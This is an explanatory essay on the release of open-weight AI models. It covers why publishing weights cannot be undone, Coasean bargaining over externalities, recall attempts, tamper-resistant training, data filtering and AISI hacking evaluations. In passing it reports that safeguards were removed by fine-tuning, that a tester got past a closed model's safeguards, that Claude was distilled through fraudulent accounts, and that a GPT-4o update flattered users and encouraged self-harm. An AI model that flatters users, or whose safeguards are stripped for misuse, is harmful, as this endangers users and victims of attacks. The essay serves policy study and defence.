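# Open-weight AI models: why release cannot be undone, and what that means for private bargaining and regulation

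## Open-weight models, external costs and private bargaining

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so users can reach the model only through a service the developer controls. Publishing a model's weights, called a release, gives researchers, companies and hobbyists a tool that was very expensive to build. It also gives the tool to people who mean harm, and the developer cannot take it back from anyone.

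Most of the people who gain or lose from the release of an open-weight model have no part in the decision. Economists call these effects on outsiders externalities, and have argued for a century about how to deal with them. Arthur Pigou proposed a tax. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the people involved could often settle the matter among themselves. Whether they could do so for AI models depends on exactly what developers hand over when they release one, and on the conditions under which Coase's argument holds.

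### What a developer gives away

A computer runs a language model by turning text into numbers, combining them with the model's weights, which are also numbers, through a long series of multiplications and additions, and using the result to predict which word is likely to come next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good. The weights then encode everything the model can do, from translating Thai to finding a flaw in a program.

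Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, and storing them less precisely, at half a byte each, reduces that to 1.4 terabytes. The model therefore fits on a few hard disks. No ordinary home computer has enough memory to run it, but a company can rent machines that do. Other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, even though training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the estimate of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research with input from more than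 100 experts.

Many people call these models "open source". Bengio and colleagues think "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them, because the developers don't publish the training data or training code, and some attach restrictive licences. They rank the ways of releasing a model on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers can use it through a chat application, then through a programming interface, then through an interface that also lets them fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) without holding the weights. Downloadable weights come next, and at the open end the developer publishes weights, data and code with no restriction on use. The step from interface to download matters far more for control than any other step on the scale.

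The provider of a closed model can control its use because every request passes through the provider's computers. It can log requests and search the logs for signs that someone is developing a weapon or planning a break-in. Besides training the model to decline certain requests, it can run a filter that blocks them before the model responds. It can also ban customers. When someone finds a flaw, the provider can correct the model for all users at once, or withdraw it if the flaw is serious enough.

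A developer that publishes its weights keeps almost none of this control. Any training to decline harmful requests remains in the published model, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, and Bengio and colleagues judge such safeguards much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one. A filter on the developer's servers does not cover copies run elsewhere. The developer can release a corrected version of the model but cannot make anyone install it.

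Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as a hosted service on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because, as *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported, demand had outrun its computing capacity. The pause had nothing to do with safety, but a provider could restrict access in the same way for safety reasons. On 27 July, Moonshot published the weights. After that, it could still close its own sign-up page, but this would not stop new users from using K3 on someone else's machines.

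DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has written this difference into its rules. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assesses downloadable models and its hosted service separately under a policy dated December 2026. Before releasing a model's weights, it must test the model without the hosted service's safeguards, since outsiders could run it that way.

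A provider that keeps a model closed can still permanently lose its powers over it if someone steals the weights. The thief would have everything that someone who downloads an open-weight model has, and the stolen model could be more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

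### Who publishes capable weights

Most of the capable open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Hedlin names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The rest of the world noticed the shift to Chinese models only when DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. New weights now appear every few weeks. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and TechNode reported on 4 December that Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

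Western companies also publish weights. Amazon (2026) released a model called Ergo on 1 December and compared it with open-weight rivals including Large 4, from the French company Mistral. The best closed models remain some months ahead on most measures.

Open-weight models are copied on a large scale, though the exact amount is hard to establish. Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to a figure from China's industry ministry reported in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models also made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and present the models' spread as a success. Download counts also don't measure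 the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file many times.

A company can benefit from giving away an expensive model. Krywko suggests that release let Moonshot, which was short of computing power, spread its model through other people's machines. People's Daily notes that developers can still earn money by hosting the model themselves, building agent services on it, or fine-tuning it for clients. Licences vary, with DeepSeek publishing the October version of V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits nearly any use, and Moonshot writing its own licence for K3.1 Pro. Because the value of a release to its developer is finite, somebody might, in principle, pay the developer to hold the model back.

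### Externalities, and two remedies

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who have no part in the decision that causes it. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) gives the example of a smoker sitting near a non-smoker. The smoker weighs the pleasure of the cigarette against its price but doesn't count the other person's discomfort, and so smokes more than would be best for the two of them together.

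Releasing an open-weight model has both positive and negative externalities. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, which keeps patient records in the building, and a team can adapt it to a minority language, without paying the developer. If a criminal uses the same model to empty someone's bank account, the developer does not bear the victim's loss. A developer that considers only its own revenue and costs will therefore undercount the benefits and the harms, and the two errors will not necessarily cancel out.

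Suppose a release is worth 10 units of money to a developer and costs a neighbour 15, net of anything the neighbour gains. The release causes an overall loss of 5, but if the law permits it and the two do not bargain, the developer will go ahead.

Pigou's remedy is a tax equal to the harm. If the government charges 15 for the release, a developer who stands to gain 10 drops the plan. One who stands to gain 20 releases the model, pays the 15 and keeps 5, which is the right result because the gain exceeds the harm. By the same reasoning, the government should subsidise activities that benefit others. However, the government has to find out that the harm is 15, and the neighbour receives none of the tax unless the government passes it on.

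Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), asked what would happen if the developer and the neighbour could make a deal. If the developer holds the right to release, the neighbour would pay up to 15 to avoid the harm and the developer would accept anything above 10 to give up the plan, so a payment of 12 leaves both better off. If the neighbour holds the right to forbid release, the developer would have to pay at least 15 for permission to do something worth only 10, so it would not buy permission. The developer does not release in either case, and only the distribution of money differs.

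| Who holds the right | What happens | Developer | Neighbour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, no deal possible | Release | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Developer, neighbour pays 12 | No release | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| Neighbour | No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This argument does not in itself favour caution. If the developer's gain rises to 20, the release happens under either rule. When the developer holds the right, the neighbour will offer at most 15 to stop the release, which is less than the developer would gain from it, and when the neighbour holds the right, the developer can buy consent for between 15 and 20. In general, the release goes ahead when the developer's gain, *b*, is larger than the neighbour's harm, *h*, whoever starts with the right. The economist George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem.

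Lü credits Leonid Hurwicz with proving that bargaining leads to the same outcome whoever starts with the right only if people have a particular kind of preference, in which a person's wellbeing is the value of the thing at stake plus the money left over: *U* = *v*(*Q*) + *m*. This means that growing richer or poorer must not change what the neighbour thinks safety is worth. The example also assumes that the neighbour has the money. A neighbour with savings of 8 cannot offer 12, but would turn down 12 if they held the right to forbid, so for someone that poor the starting right decides the outcome.

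### What the bargain takes for granted

Lü reads Coase as tracing externalities to unclear property rights, and clear rights are the first thing the bargain requires. If the developer and the neighbour each expect to win in court, neither sees a reason to pay the other. Lü's formal version of the theorem includes this requirement by giving every good exactly one owner. Each exchange takes place between two people who both prefer what they get to what they give up, and trade continues until no pair can improve on what it has. Model weights fit this description only before release. Afterwards, any number of people can hold the same weights at once, and the developer has nothing left to sell back.

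The two parties also need to know how much harm a release would do. If the neighbour estimates the harm at 6 when it is actually 15, they will offer at most 6, and the developer will turn that down and release the model. A neighbour who overestimates the harm may pay to stop a harmless release.

A private bargain also depends on the developer keeping its promise. Suppose the neighbour pays the developer 12 not to publish the weights, and a month later the developer publishes them anyway. With most nuisances, a court can order the offender to stop, which makes such a promise worth paying for, but a court cannot undo the release of weights.

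Economists use the term transaction costs for the costs of making a deal, including finding the other party, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. In the example the deal saves 5, so if lawyers and monitoring cost 6, no deal will happen. The outcome then depends entirely on the law, with the developer releasing the model if it holds the right but not if the neighbour does. Transaction costs are small in the example because there is only one neighbour, but they rise steeply as more people take part in the negotiation.

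Coase assumed zero transaction costs in the first part of his article, then dropped the assumption as very unrealistic. He went on to compare imperfect arrangements: bargaining, bringing both activities under one firm, government regulation, and leaving the harm alone. He thought regulation was most likely to help where a nuisance such as smoke affects many people. His article therefore does not support the view that private deals will resolve any externality.

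A factory and its neighbours can renegotiate a poor bargain over smoke, because the factory can stop polluting and the smoke will disperse. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so renegotiating afterwards cannot undo a poor bargain. The harm from a dangerous enough model could also reach people in every country, most of whom have never heard of its developer. Which of Coase's assumptions about bargaining still hold when the act is irreversible and anyone could be a victim?

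## What can and cannot be undone after weights are published

People who call a release irreversible may mean that nobody can recall the copies, that nobody can make the model's capabilities scarce again, or that nobody can repair the harm. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

If every copy of an open-weight model that writes convincing scam emails disappeared overnight, scammers would switch to another model and the capability would be as common as before. If copies of a very large model are everywhere but only a few hundred organisations have machines that can run it, the capability stays fairly scarce for a while, even though nobody can recall the copies. Whether anyone can repair the harm depends on the kind of harm. A bank can refund stolen money and a company can rebuild a wrecked network from backups, but nobody can make leaked medical records secret again or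 bring a dead person back. A closed model could also contribute to a death before its provider withdrew it.

### From the first download to private use

A developer usually publishes a model by uploading its weights to a site such as Hugging Face. It can delete the files at any time, and if nobody has downloaded them yet, this undoes the release completely. The developer has little time to do this, because even large models download quickly. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a copy stored at half a byte per weight takes up 1.4 terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, can transfer that in about 19 minutes. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes about 11 seconds.

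After the first download, the developer needs other people's cooperation to withdraw the weights. The hosting site can take down the page and, if it required users to sign in, may know who downloaded the files. A court can order those people to delete their copies and punish anyone it catches disobeying, but it cannot check whether a laboratory abroad has kept one. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot reverse the release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, call this asymmetry a defining feature of managing the risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

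Some people who download the weights upload them again elsewhere. Commercial sites that host these mirrors usually obey legal orders, but peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent have no central server to shut down, because everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. A developer who wants a mirror removed also needs legal grounds. US copyright law lets an owner demand that a site take down an unauthorised copy, but lawyers dispute whether anyone can own copyright in a model's weights. A developer that chose a permissive licence has already authorised the copies. Apache 2.0, a common choice, describes the permission it grants as perpetual and irrevocable. A state can order companies within its borders to drop a model whatever the licence allows, but companies elsewhere may ignore the order.

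Users also compress the model to run on cheaper machines, fine-tune it for a speciality, or merge it with another model. A site that searches for exact copies of the original files will miss these altered versions. Researchers are developing ways to trace a modified version back to its original model, or to plant an identifying mark in the weights. In August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, wrote in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that these techniques could be useful in the way fingerprints are, although people can evade them with some effort. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in one popular model can also persist in many products at once, because the maintainer of each modified version has to adopt the fix.

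Some people alter open-weight models for malicious purposes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Making such images is a crime in many countries, but those laws have not taken the tools out of circulation.

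When someone runs a copy offline on their own machine, nobody else keeps a log. A company hosting an image generator can mark every picture as synthetic, but Tse and colleagues note that someone running the weights privately can leave the marks out. Police can still arrest a person who commits a crime with the model and seize the machine, but without a log they have to find the person by other means, such as following a payment, and usually after the crime.

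In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

### Two attempted recalls

Meta announced LLaMA, its first Llama model, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed to use them for non-commercial research. On 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests under US copyright law, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the weights, but copies kept circulating on BitTorrent. By 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software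 that could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. In July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

The takedown requests made LLaMA a little harder to find and probably discouraged established companies from building products on it, since Meta could have sued them for using an unlicensed copy. The requests changed almost nothing for hobbyists, who could still download the model over BitTorrent.

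Microsoft had a weaker legal position when it tried to withdraw a model a year later. On 15 April 2024, a team of its researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of models built partly on weights from Mistral. Within about a day the team took the models down, saying it had forgotten to run a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before release. By then other people had the weights, and the Apache 2.0 licence on the published versions allowed them to share copies. Users uploaded copies to Hugging Face, and commercial hosts offered the largest published version to their customers, so WizardLM-2 was still available a month later.

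Neither company did much more than remove pages and send notices, and neither had evidence that its model was dangerous. A government that feared mass deaths would try harder, for example by prosecuting people who shared the files, so its recall could achieve more. But these cases suggest it would have to begin quickly, since LLaMA spread beyond its developer's control after a week of restricted sharing, and WizardLM-2 after about a day in public. AISI still considers halting downloads a useful response to a dangerous release, because it slows the spread even though it can't reverse it.

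### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic withdrew two closed models worldwide in a few hours. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter, which probably relied on export control law, told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

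The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department had reversed its ban on Fable 5 by 1 July, when *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) discussed the aftermath. Anthropic restored the models.

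The government could change its mind because the weights had stayed on machines under Anthropic's control. Had Anthropic published them in May, the same letter would have shut down the company's own service but not the downloaded copies. Even so, the shutdown did not take back what users had already obtained. Someone who had used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software on 11 June would still have known about it on 13 June.

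The shutdown also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Without warning, they lost a tool they relied on. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Graylin and Rosenwasser say it advertised the model as something any business could download and run on its own hardware, whatever happened at a border. Customers can build on an open-weight model knowing that no provider can alter or discontinue it. This is a real advantage of irreversible release, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists it among the benefits of open weights.

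### What fades or can be limited

Many people use large open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the models for them. If the main hosting companies drop a model, these users lose access unless they find another host or get their own machines to run it. A host can also keep logs and turn away customers, much as the developer of a closed model can, but a customer it bans can go to a less careful competitor. A developer can also stop publishing corrections and instructions for an old model, which makes it less attractive to businesses, though volunteers can maintain it.

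Hardware is a stronger limit for the very largest models. Nvidia's H200, a chip common in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Storing Kimi K3's weights in memory takes at least ten H200s at half a byte per weight, more than fit in a standard eight-chip server, and 40 at two bytes per weight. Fine-tuning usually needs even more memory. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

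That conclusion holds for now, with some qualifications. A group can rent chips instead of buying them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for K3 also lets other companies run the model on their own infrastructure, so a user without suitable hardware may only need an account with one of those companies. If a well-resourced group fine-tunes a harmful version, it can pass the result on to others, who then don't have to repeat the work. Storage is also far cheaper than computing power, so someone can keep K3 on a few disks today and run it in five years, when suitable machines may cost much less.

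Models also become less useful as better ones appear. Few people have any reason to use the original LLaMA today, because newer open-weight models of the same size or smaller do more, so its leak hardly matters now, though it remains irreversible. AISI suggests that developers can speed this up by replacing a harmful model with a safer one. This works well for ordinary users, who want the best tool available, but a criminal may prefer the old model because it lacks the new safeguards and can still do everything it could on the day of its release. Criminals gain less from it when potential victims improve their defences, or when other available tools do the same job.

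The speed of this decline strongly affects the total damage. Suppose criminals cause 10 units of damage a month with a model and would cause none without it. If the model is closed and its provider withdraws it after two months, the total is 20. If the model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it, but suppose improving defences steadily halve the monthly damage every *T* months. The total then approaches 10 × *T* / ln 2, which is about 173 units if the damage halves every year and about 43 if it halves every three months. Fast defensive work can therefore make up for much of the lost control, at least where defences can reduce the harm. This calculation assumes criminals have no substitute. If they could switch to an equally good model, withdrawing this one would prevent much less damage.

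### Refusals and tamper-resistant training

Developers could worry less about losing control of the copies if a model's safeguards survived its release, but the provider's filters do not. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but AISI finds that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. The training changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to change the behaviour back.

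AISI met little resistance when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functioned without its source code, but the testers easily got past these refusals. According to Park, a British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also found that the model's built-in safeguards failed to block offensive hacking. Tse and colleagues cite research which found that users can weaken a model's refusals unintentionally by fine-tuning it on common, harmless data.

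Tamper-resistant training is meant to build safeguards that withstand later fine-tuning. One method, called circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when a forbidden subject comes up. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, and each adjustment is called a step. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers in earlier studies could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. AISI judged in 2025 that minutes were enough. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology.

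### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

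The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 scientific papers. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The team tried two approaches for the rest. The stricter one discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data and 9 percent of the data for a shorter final phase. The milder one also discarded every flagged document in the main phase, but in the final phase it used a small language model to review flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

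The team then tested the models with biology questions that were related to weapons work but harmless in themselves. When the questions offered no multiple-choice options, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not fall. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted learning the subject, and filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after training.

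This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can outlast release, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge its limits. An attacker able to run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run many thousands at little extra cost. They think collecting good training material would be harder. The questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection might take more expertise. The expense and expertise required could stop an individual or a small group, but are unlikely to stop a state that already employs the experts.

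The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may be able to make up for what it never learned, and models now commonly work as agents with search tools. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against supplied passages, but no defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The models were also small by 2026 standards, were not trained as chat assistants, and were tested on only one subject.

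Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which the filtering applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss proved ineffective. They conclude from the research as a whole that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and works poorly against general tendencies such as producing abusive text. It may also fail where harmful and useful knowledge are hard to separate, as in computer security, where attackers and defenders both need to know how to find flaws. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design molecules, was effective and selective but didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning.

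### Training knowledge into removable modules

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it. A vaccine researcher may want the virology that a developer would rather not give to everyone, and serving both groups would require training two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a way to get both versions from a single training run. Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company, collaborated on the work.

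Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the main part of the model. When the training data turns to virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the main part learns only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The output of a layer is the sum of the outputs of its active parts:

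*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σ *mᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*h*ᵢₙ)

Here *h*ᵢₙ is the layer's input, *Eᵢ* is the calculation part *i* performs on it, and *mᵢ* is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main part is always on. On a hosted service, the provider could switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories. Before publishing the weights, it could delete the module, so downloaders would never receive that module's weights.

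Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They scored each model by how much ordinary training it would take to predict text on a subject equally well. A score of 1 matches an ordinary model trained on all the data, and a score of 0.6 matches that model 60 percent of the way through its training. Deleting a module lowered the score on its subject about as much as never training on that subject, with little effect on anything else. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much computation.

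GRAM did better than filtering when the developer could not label all the data. When only half the data was labelled, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, because the unlabelled documents stayed in the training data, while GRAM reduced the score to 0.60. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about that subject. This could matter a great deal in practice, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

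The evidence that an attacker could not restore the knowledge is weaker. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and GRAM held up about as well as filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much text in their attack. Resistance improved as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but the number of passages stayed the same, so the attack became smaller in proportion to the training it was meant to reverse. Roland and colleagues describe their attack as the work of a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover some of the knowledge.

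Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments. Nobody knows yet whether the separation would hold at that scale, or after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers measured how well their models predict text, which only roughly indicates whether someone could use them to do damage. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so. In a July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic nevertheless mentioned the research as a possible way to make them safer.

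Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to increase how much fine-tuning and data this takes. Filtering the training data and modular training can help, but only if the developer plans for them before training begins. If the developer later finds that the filter missed a dangerous set of papers, it can train and publish a better model, but the first one stays in circulation with that knowledge in its weights.

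## How long withholding a model delays the spread of its capabilities

A developer that doubts its safeguards would survive release can withhold the model's weights. But another developer can train a different model with the same capabilities, so one developer acting alone can delay the spread of those capabilities only for as long as that takes.

### How others catch up

The most obvious way for rivals to match a withheld model is to train a comparable one themselves. The leader's success shows them that it can be done, and they can read published research and hire experienced staff. Better methods also let them use less computing power than the leader did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 in December 2025, although Epoch AI estimates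 that training it took a fifth as much computation as training GPT-4. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

Distillation can be faster still. The follower asks a leading model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill any closed model it can query, without permission, so keeping the weights private does not prevent it.

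Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Most of the questions were about programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

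Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But outsiders cannot inspect its logs, and Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. Anthropic attributes a significant part of the Chinese laboratories' progress to the copying but gives no measurement, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped.

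Theft of the weights would remove the delay for the thief. A company can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves its computers. At 100 megabits a second, 1.4 terabytes of weights would take about 31 hours to copy, which gives security staff some time to notice. A government that stole a model might prefer to keep it secret, in which case the capability would spread to that government but not to the public.

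Falling costs then bring a capability within reach of more people. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline was fastest for newly reached scores, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

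*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes part of the fall to better algorithms. Both estimates are based on prices, which may fall because companies are selling at a loss. Roodman and Bye also did not test hacking. If the cost of hacking fell at their average rate, an attack that needs $1,300 of computing today would need $100 next year. Hardware requirements fall too. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

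### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking. It took two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, found earlier closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between the release dates.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months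 before it.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even at release.

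AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which helps if the model sometimes succeeds but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro.

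AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. When a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI also warns against applying the result beyond hacking.

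### Later measurements and biology

AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of subjects in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security.

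| Measured by | Subject | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | All subjects tested | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Frontier at the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months, to release of weights |
| Epoch AI | General index, since January 2026 | Best available | Frontier at the time | 4 months on average |

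These figures do not show the gap steadily closing. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag in general capabilities at three months, and AISI thinks the gap in hacking has stayed roughly the same since July. Open-weight models and the closed models they follow are both improving quickly.

The estimated delay also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models on public mathematics contests. When CAISI ran a private test that involved rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5. The private result is probably the better guide, because developers can train on material that resembles a public test.

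A measured lag can also reflect a developer's choice. Moonshot AI says that before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, it reduced the model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and someone who fine-tunes it might recover some of the ability Moonshot removed.

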